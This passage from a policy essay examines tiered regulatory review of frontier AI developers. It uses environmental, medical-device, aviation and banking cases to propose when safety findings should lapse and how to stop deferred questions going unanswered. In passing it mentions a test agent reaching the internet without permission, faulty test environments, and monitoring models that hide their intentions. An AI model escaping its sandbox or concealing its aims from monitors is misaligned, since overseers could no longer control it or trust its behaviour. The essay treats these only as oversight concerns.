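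The revision dates of a company's documents are an imperfect measure of how quickly its practice changes, because a revision may only tidy the wording and a company can change how it works without revising anything. The events of summer 2026 are better evidence. Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had introduced new safety and security requirements, and Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it began searching its records. A June description of either company's testing practice would have been wrong by September because of an incident, not a more capable model.

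Developers' practices seem to stay the same for months and then change all at once. A yearly review suits this pattern badly because it will often take place when nothing has changed and will miss the weeks when the changes happen.

Some findings probably last. Who owns the company, which official can stop a launch and how the board learns of bad news may stay the same across many models. But they still need occasional checks because they can change without a new model or a public incident, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a firm that quietly abolishes its internal governance.

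### Specific findings wear out first

AI would sharpen the problem that the 2003 task force found with NEPA's most specific programmatic documents, which were the hardest to keep current.

A finding that a developer's filter blocked 97 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks could be out of date with the next model, or as soon as users find a new way of phrasing the requests. A finding that the same developer requires two people to approve any change to the filter, and logs each approval, could hold for years. But the reviewer of the next model will want to know whether the filter works, and the finding about approvals hardly helps with that.

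Making findings vague is a poor way to keep a review from going out of date. A finding that the company "takes security seriously" would never expire, but only because nothing could contradict it. The breeder program's forecasts also showed that a document can last a long time and still be inaccurate.

Attaching conditions to a finding works better. The examiner could find that staff can monitor any model whose written reasoning is easy to follow and whose horizon is below 12 hours, rather than that they can monitor the company's models in general. The conditional finding lasts better because it states when it stops applying. A model can still outgrow the conditions, but it is clear when this has happened. Birch, which had a new training method and a 90-hour horizon, would fall outside the finding without anyone having to amend the program review.

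The Council on Environmental Quality described a related technique called adaptive management. An agency studies a range of possible results in advance, decides how it would respond to each and then monitors which one occurs. If conditions change but stay within that range, the agency can change course without writing a supplement.

If this approach had been applied to OpenAI in February 2026, the examiner would have studied two sets of cyber safeguards, the set then in use for a High model and the set planned for a Critical one. When Astra reached the Critical level, the company would have switched to controls that the examiner had already studied. The weakness is that the second set would have been only a plan in February. An examiner can check that a plan is complete and that the company has bought the equipment, but testing whether the controls hold up against a Critical model requires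 a Critical model. The new controls should therefore be tested when the company switches to them, but a second program review should not be required.

### Rules for ending reliance

A law can end reliance on old findings after a set date, when capabilities change, or when a specified event occurs. It can also require regular filings or place evaluators inside the company to notice changes as they happen. The table applies each rule to a program review of OpenAI that finished on February 28, 2026. The dates assume each rule worked as intended.

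| Rule | When it would first have reopened the review | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after one year | February 28, 2027 | Everything that happens in between |
| Expiry at a capability limit | By August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra | Faults that do not show up in scores |
| Expiry after a listed event | Around May 26, if unauthorized internet access by a test agent is on the list | Gradual change, and events that nobody listed |
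| Quarterly filings | May 31 or August 31, depending on what OpenAI chose to include | Whatever the developer considers minor |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly within days of May 26 | Whatever their terms of access exclude |

Nobody can dispute an expiry date, and a developer cannot hide one as it might hide an incident. Shortening the term to six months would have ended reliance on the review on August 31, one day before OpenAI named Astra Critical, but that timing would have been luck. Every renewal also takes experts away from testing models. Expiry dates are most useful as a backstop for findings that no other rule has reopened.

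A capability limit tracks model capability, the thing that changes fastest. It requires a test that still works near the limit, and METR's 16-hour ceiling shows how easily developers can outgrow one. When a test no longer distinguishes between models, every finding that relies on it should lapse, even if no model has formally passed the limit. Capability scores would not have exposed Anthropic's faulty test environment, because the fault was unrelated to how capable the models were.

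Reviews triggered by events catch that kind of fault if someone notices it. The list of triggering events should name facts that leave little room for judgment, such as a test agent reaching the internet without permission, or the developer adopting a new training method or revising its safety framework. "Serious incident" is too vague, as OpenAI's response to the June 27 alert showed.

Lists of events also miss slow change. If a company approves each release with slightly less testing than the one before, no single approval looks like an event. Quarterly filings can reveal the decline if they report the same numbers every time, such as the hours of outside testing before each release. ARI's proposed quarterly reports on automated research have this advantage, as do the summaries of internal risks that California receives every three months by default.

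Quarterly filings are less timely than they sound. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold between filings. OpenAI's first warning came 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, so if the dates had been different, the whole sequence could have fallen between two filings. The developer also writes the filings, so the regulator will not learn from them about problems the developer has missed.

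### Evaluators inside the company

Permanently placing outsiders in the company would shorten the delay most. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

The pledge remains voluntary. At the start of December, no federal law required either company to admit embedded evaluators or keep them. The White House accord of September 29, which both companies signed, provides for an outside auditor, but it is also voluntary. An auditor who visits to check the controls does a different job from an evaluator who sees the work every day.

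Embedded evaluators would need powers that a pledge does not guarantee before they could replace an expiry date in a tiered scheme. They would have to be able to read the logs of internal tests, not only the summaries, and to tell the regulator, without first asking the company, that a finding no longer holds. The terms of their work could also limit what they report. METR and Redwood Research's investigation, for example, excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. An evaluator bound by the same terms would have had no standing to report that a safeguard had gone out of date, even after a year on site.

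Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, and a change that would surprise an outsider can look normal to them if it happened in small steps. Bank supervisors have the same problem with their standing teams. Rotating the evaluators would help, though new ones would need time to learn the company's systems. A yearly inspection by people from outside the team would also help, which is a better reason to inspect every year than the assumption that findings stay current for a year.

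### A separate life for each finding

None of these rules suits a whole program review, because its findings are of such different kinds. A statute could require the regulator to give each finding its own conditions for expiry. The finding on who can stop a launch might last a year, or until the company reorganizes. The finding on monitoring would last until the training method changed or a model passed the horizon in the condition. The finding that a test environment has no internet connection should last only until the next dangerous test, since checking it takes a few minutes. The developer should have to establish the capability category afresh for each model.

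This would also make renewal less work. When OpenAI revised its framework or Anthropic changed its testing contractor, the examiner would reopen only the findings affected by the change. The regulator would need to record which facts each finding depends on. Otherwise, several findings could look current while relying on the same outdated assumption.

The law would then have to settle how a lapsed finding affects models already in use. NEPA offers little help, because an agency with no further decision to make need not update its review. A spraying program ends when the aircraft land, but customers and the developer's own staff keep using an AI model for months after the decision to release it. If the examiner discovers that the monitoring never worked and the regulator waits until the next model's review to act, every current model would stay in use under a finding that the regulator knows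 is false.

Shutting down every model that relies on a lapsed finding at once would usually be excessive, and the threat of it would discourage developers from reporting problems. A workable rule would immediately stop new models from relying on the finding and give the developer a short, fixed period to show that each model already in use is safe without it. The EU code allows six months after a reference model loses its safe status. That would do no harm for a finding about paperwork, but it would be a long time for a finding about whether anyone can detect a model's misbehavior, where a few weeks would be easier to defend.

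## Whether approval of a program weakens the later reviews

Expiry rules deal with findings that were true when the examiner made them, but tiering can also fail because nobody made the finding. Critics fear that the program reviewer will leave a hard question for the model reviews because the answer depends on the model, and that the model reviewer will treat it as settled because the developer has an approved program. Each reviewer could then point to the other's work, although neither had answered the question.

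Suppose a program examiner wants to know whether a developer's staff could detect a model that hides its intentions. The examiner cannot test this on models that do not exist yet, so they write that the developer will assess its monitoring for each new model. A year later, the short form for a new model describes the monitoring as "approved in the program review". Both statements are accurate, but nobody has tested the monitoring.

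Two reviews can be worse than one if each reviewer relaxes because of the other. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone would notice a certain fault 80 percent of the time. Two such reviewers working independently would both miss it only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if each relaxes and notices the fault only 40 percent of the time, both will miss it 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 20 percent for the one careful reviewer. The pair does better than the one careful reviewer only if each notices the fault more than about 55 percent of the time. These figures are invented, and real reviewers are not fully independent, since they may rely on the same company documents.

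### The shell game

The best-known version of this complaint appears in *Modernizing NEPA Implementation*, the interagency NEPA Task Force's 2003 report to the Council on Environmental Quality. Members of the public and regulatory agencies worried that programmatic documents often amount to a "shell game" over when and where agencies will address deferred issues. A shell game is a street swindle in which the pea is never under the cup the player picks.

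According to the NEPA Task Force, people were concerned that agencies described issues vaguely in the broad document and then did not fully explore them in the site-specific review. They also feared that the later review would never happen, or would happen without them. So they pressed agencies to put site-specific analysis into the broad document, which left readers confused about its purpose. Some agencies gave up on tiering. If people distrust the later reviews, a broad review may therefore not save the time it was meant to.

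The task force collected opinions and did not count how often agencies failed to address a deferred issue. It also met agencies that liked tiering, and found that programmatic documents worked when agencies explained how later reviews would handle the deferred issues. It wanted the Council to require a "roadmap" showing where and when agencies would address each one.

Eleven years later, the Council on Environmental Quality issued softer guidance, which called for timeframes or criteria only "if possible". It usefully added that in a programmatic assessment, the shorter kind of broad review, the agency should explain why the effects it is deferring make no difference to its current decision. An AI examiner would often find this hard. If nobody knows whether a developer can monitor its next model, it is hard to justify approving the program before finding out.

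### Two oil platforms and a root fungus

The Interior Department wrote a national impact statement on offshore oil leasing in 1975 and a regional one on California's Santa Barbara Channel in 1976. It prepared detailed environmental assessments instead of new impact statements for two new platforms in the channel, Sun Oil's Henry and Chevron's Grace. It also relied on a 1971 statement that covered Henry. The department argued that neither platform would have a significant effect and that, even if one did, existing statements had already analyzed a similar platform. Get Oil Out, a California environmental group, sued, fearing that an earthquake could damage the platforms and cause a spill in the channel, which had already had a major one in 1969.

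Lind's *The Tiering of Impact Statements* (1980), a law journal comment, follows the case. The federal district court at first rejected the assessments as inadequate. The department then supplied its reasons and a further assessment, prepared jointly with California, and in 1979 the court let the platforms go ahead. The court decided only whether the department had used its discretion properly, not whether a broad statement can in principle replace a site-specific one.

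Lind objected that tiering is supposed to be vertical, moving from a nation to a region to a site. The department had also tiered horizontally by borrowing the statement for a different platform in a different place. The EU code's comparison between a new AI model and a "safe reference model" is also horizontal. The code at least sets conditions for the comparison, but it has the same weakness, because a reviewer who studies how similar the two models are may never study the new model itself.

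Other courts had tried to define when an agency could rely on the broad statement alone or postpone a question. Lind describes a grazing permit case in which the court would have accepted a programmatic statement alone only if it covered local conditions in enough detail for officials to weigh each project and for the public to comment on it. A program review of an AI developer cannot meet that standard for a model that nobody has trained. In an offshore oil case that Lind also describes, the court asked whether it was "meaningfully possible" to get the information now and how important the information was for deciding whether to continue.

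This second test works well for AI. An examiner can find out today whether a developer's test machines are connected to the internet, so the program review should not defer that question. Nobody can know yet whether the filters will work on next year's model. The program review can reasonably defer that question if the approval does not commit anyone to using the model.

Urgency can weaken later reviews even when a judge sees the problem. In a 1980 case about oil shale, a federal appeals court accepted a seven-year-old impact statement, partly because a program supervisor had given assurances that the environmental effects had not changed. One judge called the procedure an "end run" around NEPA but voted for it because he thought the energy crisis had made oil shale too important. An AI regulator would hear similar arguments about competition with China.

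The Ninth Circuit's *Kern v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2002) is a nearly pure example of the shell game. A root fungus kills Port Orford cedars in southwestern Oregon and can travel in the mud on logging trucks. In 1994, the Bureau of Land Management wrote guidelines for limiting its spread but did not put them through NEPA review. The same year, it published an impact statement for its Coos Bay District plan. In the statement's only two sentences on the fungus, the bureau promised to follow the guidelines and left the effects on the cedar to later site reviews.

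The bureau proposed timber sales in one part of the district in 1996. Its site assessment dropped the fungus from the analysis because following the guidelines "should reduce the spread" of the disease. The bureau then made eight sales. It added an analysis of the fungus in 1998, after environmentalists had sued and several of the sales had taken place.

The Ninth Circuit rejected both reviews. It held that the bureau could not defer a foreseeable problem that it was able to study in the plan. Otherwise, a broad statement could omit any effect that might recur on a smaller scale at a particular site. The court also refused to let either document tier to the guidelines. It had ruled in 1998 that the guidelines needed no review of their own, partly because they were not a final decision. If the documents could tier to them, the bureau could rely on the guidelines everywhere without ever having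 to defend them.

The court then held that a later review must cover more when the first review leaves a gap. Because the plan's statement had not analyzed the fungus, the site assessment had to cover the combined effect of other foreseeable sales in the district. The bureau had looked only inside the area of the eight sales and had not estimated the chance that trucks would carry infected mud out of it. One of the three judges dissented on this point, and her view may have more support now that the Supreme Court has told judges to defer to agencies on the scope of their reviews. The ban on tiering to unreviewed documents rests on separate reasoning. The same court applied that ban again to a watershed study, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Klamath-Siskiyou Wildlands Ctr. v. Bureau of Land Management* (2004).

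A developer's unexamined safety framework cannot serve as a first tier, for the same reason the cedar guidelines could not. Suppose a developer promises safeguards "appropriate to the risk" in its framework, then states in a model report that it applied the safeguards the framework requires. A regulator who accepted both documents would have approved nothing specific. An AI statute could copy both of the court's rules by barring reliance on an unexamined framework and requiring the model review to fully cover any subject the program review left out.

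AI differs from forestry in two ways that make the shell game harder to stop. The plaintiffs in *Kern* could find the gap by reading the bureau's documents, while much of the evidence on an AI developer's security would be confidential. The court also ruled five years after the bureau decided to go ahead with the sales. An AI model would probably have been out of use by then, so the regulator cannot rely on the courts to enforce the link between the tiers.

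### The FDA's attempt to certify companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried something close to program review for medical software, such as software that helps diagnose or treat a disease. Companies change this software often, and the agency doubted that a legal framework dating from 1976 suited it. In July 2017, the FDA launched a "precertification" pilot. The agency would appraise a company's general practices, and companies that did well could get a shorter review of their products before sale.

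The FDA chose nine participants that September, according to its *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program Frequently Asked Questions*. *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists them as Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. FDA staff began by visiting each company for two days. The agency chose only nine because a law on government paperwork requires special approval to put identical questions to ten or more people or companies.

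The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the report that closed the pilot, describes how staff assessed companies. They met engineers, security specialists and managers, and identified 250 measures of performance, such as complaints, defects and how often a company had to withdraw an update. They checked whether a company followed its procedures, monitored the results and had ever used those results to improve a product. They learned more this way than by reading the procedures alone. An AI examiner should likewise expect to learn more by checking how a developer uses its safety framework than by only reading it.

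The FDA tested whether an appraisal could replace part of a product review by returning to software it had already assessed and substituting appraisal results for some of the usual documents. It also planned to compare mock applications built around the appraisals with ordinary reviews of new products. Every real product still went through the ordinary review.

In one result relevant to the worry about tiering, product reviewers could use either a plain statement that the company had passed, if nobody expected them to check the basis for it, or a full report that they could study in depth. A summary of intermediate detail was the least useful because it raised more questions than it answered, especially among reviewers who had not seen the appraisal process. The plain statement saves the most work, but the second reviewer has to accept the appraisal's findings without checking them. The full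 report avoids this but takes much more reading.

In September 2022, the FDA concluded that company appraisals could not replace separate clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices, and that separate reviews were particularly valuable for high-risk and novel ones. The wording leaves open whether an appraisal might be enough for some moderate-risk devices. The FDA thought the approach needed more development before it could identify any devices, even low-risk ones, that needed no further review. It still thought appraisals could make product reviews shorter and less frequent, but it needed new powers from Congress to run such a system.

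The pilot was a weak test because it had only nine volunteers and few suitable products. The first appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support decisions. No product got a lighter review, so the pilot cannot show whether reviewers would have become less careful. It does support dividing the review between the company and its products, as tiered review does. The case for product tests is stronger for AI, because general-purpose models, unlike medical devices, have no stated use that reviewers can test them against.

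### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967. FAA rules often let a manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft keep older standards for the parts that the change does not affect. The FAA also left much of the checking to Boeing employees it had authorized to act on its behalf. The MAX review therefore relied on an old approval of the product and a standing approval of the company.

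The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The early version activated only in unusual high-speed maneuvers. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. A wrong reading from a single sensor could now trigger MCAS repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

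The later review did not examine the expanded MCAS software, a failed sensor and a confused crew in combination. An international panel of aviation authorities found in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In September 2020, the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and that the company had not told the FAA. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

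Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act kept delegation and the approval of changed designs, but limited what the FAA could accept without checking. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command, and face penalties if they hide it. Before the FAA delegates the approval of a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The agency also gained more control over the company employees who act for it, and the law forbids managers from pressuring them.

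An AI developer could make the same mistake, or deceive regulators in the same way, by describing a model as an update when it can do something new. Under the reliance test, a tool that lets a model act without a person's approval should lead to a full review, however small the developer says the change is. The comparison is limited, though, because Boeing's engineers had written MCAS and knew what it was supposed to do, while an AI developer may not know about a new ability until someone finds it. Regulators were also able to ground every MAX in the world within days of the second crash, but nobody can withdraw every copy of a model whose weights are public.

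### Silicon Valley Bank

Several proposals for reviewing AI companies, including ARI's, borrow from bank supervision. In April 2023, seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank. The findings give reason to doubt that continuous supervision would solve the problem.

The bank's assets roughly tripled, from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Examiners did not fully appreciate how its weaknesses grew with it, and for a long time they kept rating it satisfactory. They did find many of the problems, and when the bank failed it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the number at similar banks. But the Fed did not make the bank fix them quickly enough, and staff were still preparing an enforcement agreement in March 2023, when depositors withdrew about $42 billion in one day.

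The Fed attributed the delay partly to its own policies. After Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, the Fed reduced its requirements and encouraged less assertive supervision, and staff felt they needed more evidence before acting. Silicon Valley Bank had also lowered its measured risk by changing some of its assumptions about interest rates, instead of reducing the actual risk. An AI developer could do the same by switching to an easier test.

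This failure differed from the one in *Kern* because the examiners asked the question and knew much of the answer. A tiered AI scheme would fail in the same way if a program review listed 31 faults and the regulator went on accepting short forms for new models. Bank supervisors do not approve each new product, however, so the bank's case cannot show how a second tier would have worked. They also have measures that experts broadly agree on, such as capital and cash. AI examiners have fewer, and could find it even harder to decide when a fault is serious enough to justify action.

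### Commitments that developers have weakened

A program review also loses value if the company weakens its program after approval. In the summer of 2026, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claimed that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" over the past two years, and that no outside standard had stopped them. ARI was campaigning for such a standard, and its article neither names the companies nor gives examples. If it means Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the record supports the claim, but much more clearly for some of them than for others.

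The clearest case is Anthropic, whose first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

The company's main reason was competition. If one careful developer stopped while the others continued, it argued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would encourage similar rules across the industry and in law, but federal law had not followed. It added regular Risk Reports and published plans for improving its safeguards. Anthropic may be right about the effect of pausing alone, but an examiner who approved its program in January 2026 partly because of the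 pledge to pause would have lost part of the basis for that approval within weeks.

OpenAI loosened its rules more conditionally. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its reasoning, much like Anthropic's, is that strict safeguards at one company achieve less if a rival offers the same dangerous ability without them.

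In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behavior that OpenAI's framework required for a model with "High" cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Whichever reading is correct, OpenAI was interpreting its own rule after it had built the model in question.

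The evidence against Google is weaker. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to publish information about how they assessed the risks of their frontier models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model report, then published one several weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. A group of British lawmakers called the delay a breach of the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Under its safety framework, Google DeepMind's decision to adopt some safeguards also depends partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

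ARI's sentence is therefore fair if "worked around" includes publishing a report late and exploiting a vague rule, but the three cases differ more than it suggests. It also omits changes that strengthened a framework, such as Google DeepMind's addition of harmful manipulation to its list of risks. ARI is largely right that no outside standard prevented the developers from doing this. Even California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not forbid a developer to weaken its framework, though it requires the developer to publish and justify any material change.

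### Protecting the second review

Supporters of tiering can address most of these cases with specific rules. The simplest is to keep a register of deferred questions. Each entry would name the question, who must answer it, and the event or date, whichever comes first, by which the answer is due. For the monitoring example, the answer might be due before anyone inside the company uses a model whose reasoning is hard to follow, and within six months in any case. If the deadline passed without an answer, the developer could not use the short review for any model the question affects.

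A register like this would have helped most in *Kern*, because the Bureau of Land Management would have had to study the fungus before it sold the timber. It would have done little about the 737 MAX, since the FAA could not list a question about a system it barely understood. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank already had a list, but it carried no automatic consequence. A rule that stopped the bank from growing while serious findings were overdue might have forced it to address them a year earlier. Losing the short review would put similar pressure on an AI developer.

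The second reviewer also needs the power to reopen the program review without permission from the developer or the colleagues who wrote it. In the oil platform case, a reviewer with that power could have asked whether the regional statement was detailed enough about earthquakes at the two sites. For the MAX, the power would have helped only with the disclosure duties that Congress added in 2020, because a reviewer must know that something has changed before deciding to re-examine it. The FDA's experience suggests assigning the model review to people who took no part in the program review, since the reviewers who had not seen the appraisals were the most likely to ask questions.

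Developers will object that they cannot plan if any official can undo an approval. The law could require a written reason for reopening an approval and limit the new inquiry to the finding in doubt, so that a question about monitoring would not lead to another inspection of the data center. If a developer withdraws a commitment that the regulator relied on, the findings based on it should lapse immediately, whatever the developer's reasons. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have withdrawn its pledge to pause, but it would have had to show that its program was safe enough without the pledge.

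Random full reviews protect against faults that nobody thought to list. Suppose a developer files eight short forms a year, and the regulator gives each one a one-in-four chance of a full review. The chance that at least one gets a full review is about 90 percent (1 − 0.75⁸), but any particular misleading form has only a 25 percent chance. Random reviews therefore work better against a fault that runs through many models, or as a deterrent, than against a single bad case. In Oregon, a full study of any one of the eight timber sales would probably have exposed the missing analysis. With the MAX, the FAA would have needed luck to pick the right system, although Boeing might have been more open if it had known that any system could get a full examination. Random reviews would have done almost nothing for Silicon Valley Bank, because its examiners already knew about many of the faults.

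All of these rules take experts' time, and a regulator with too few testers will be tempted to extend deadlines and avoid reopening old findings. The law could require it to publish the number of overdue questions for each developer every quarter, without the confidential details. If that number kept rising while new models continued to get short reviews, outsiders would know that questions were being put off from one review to the next without being answered.
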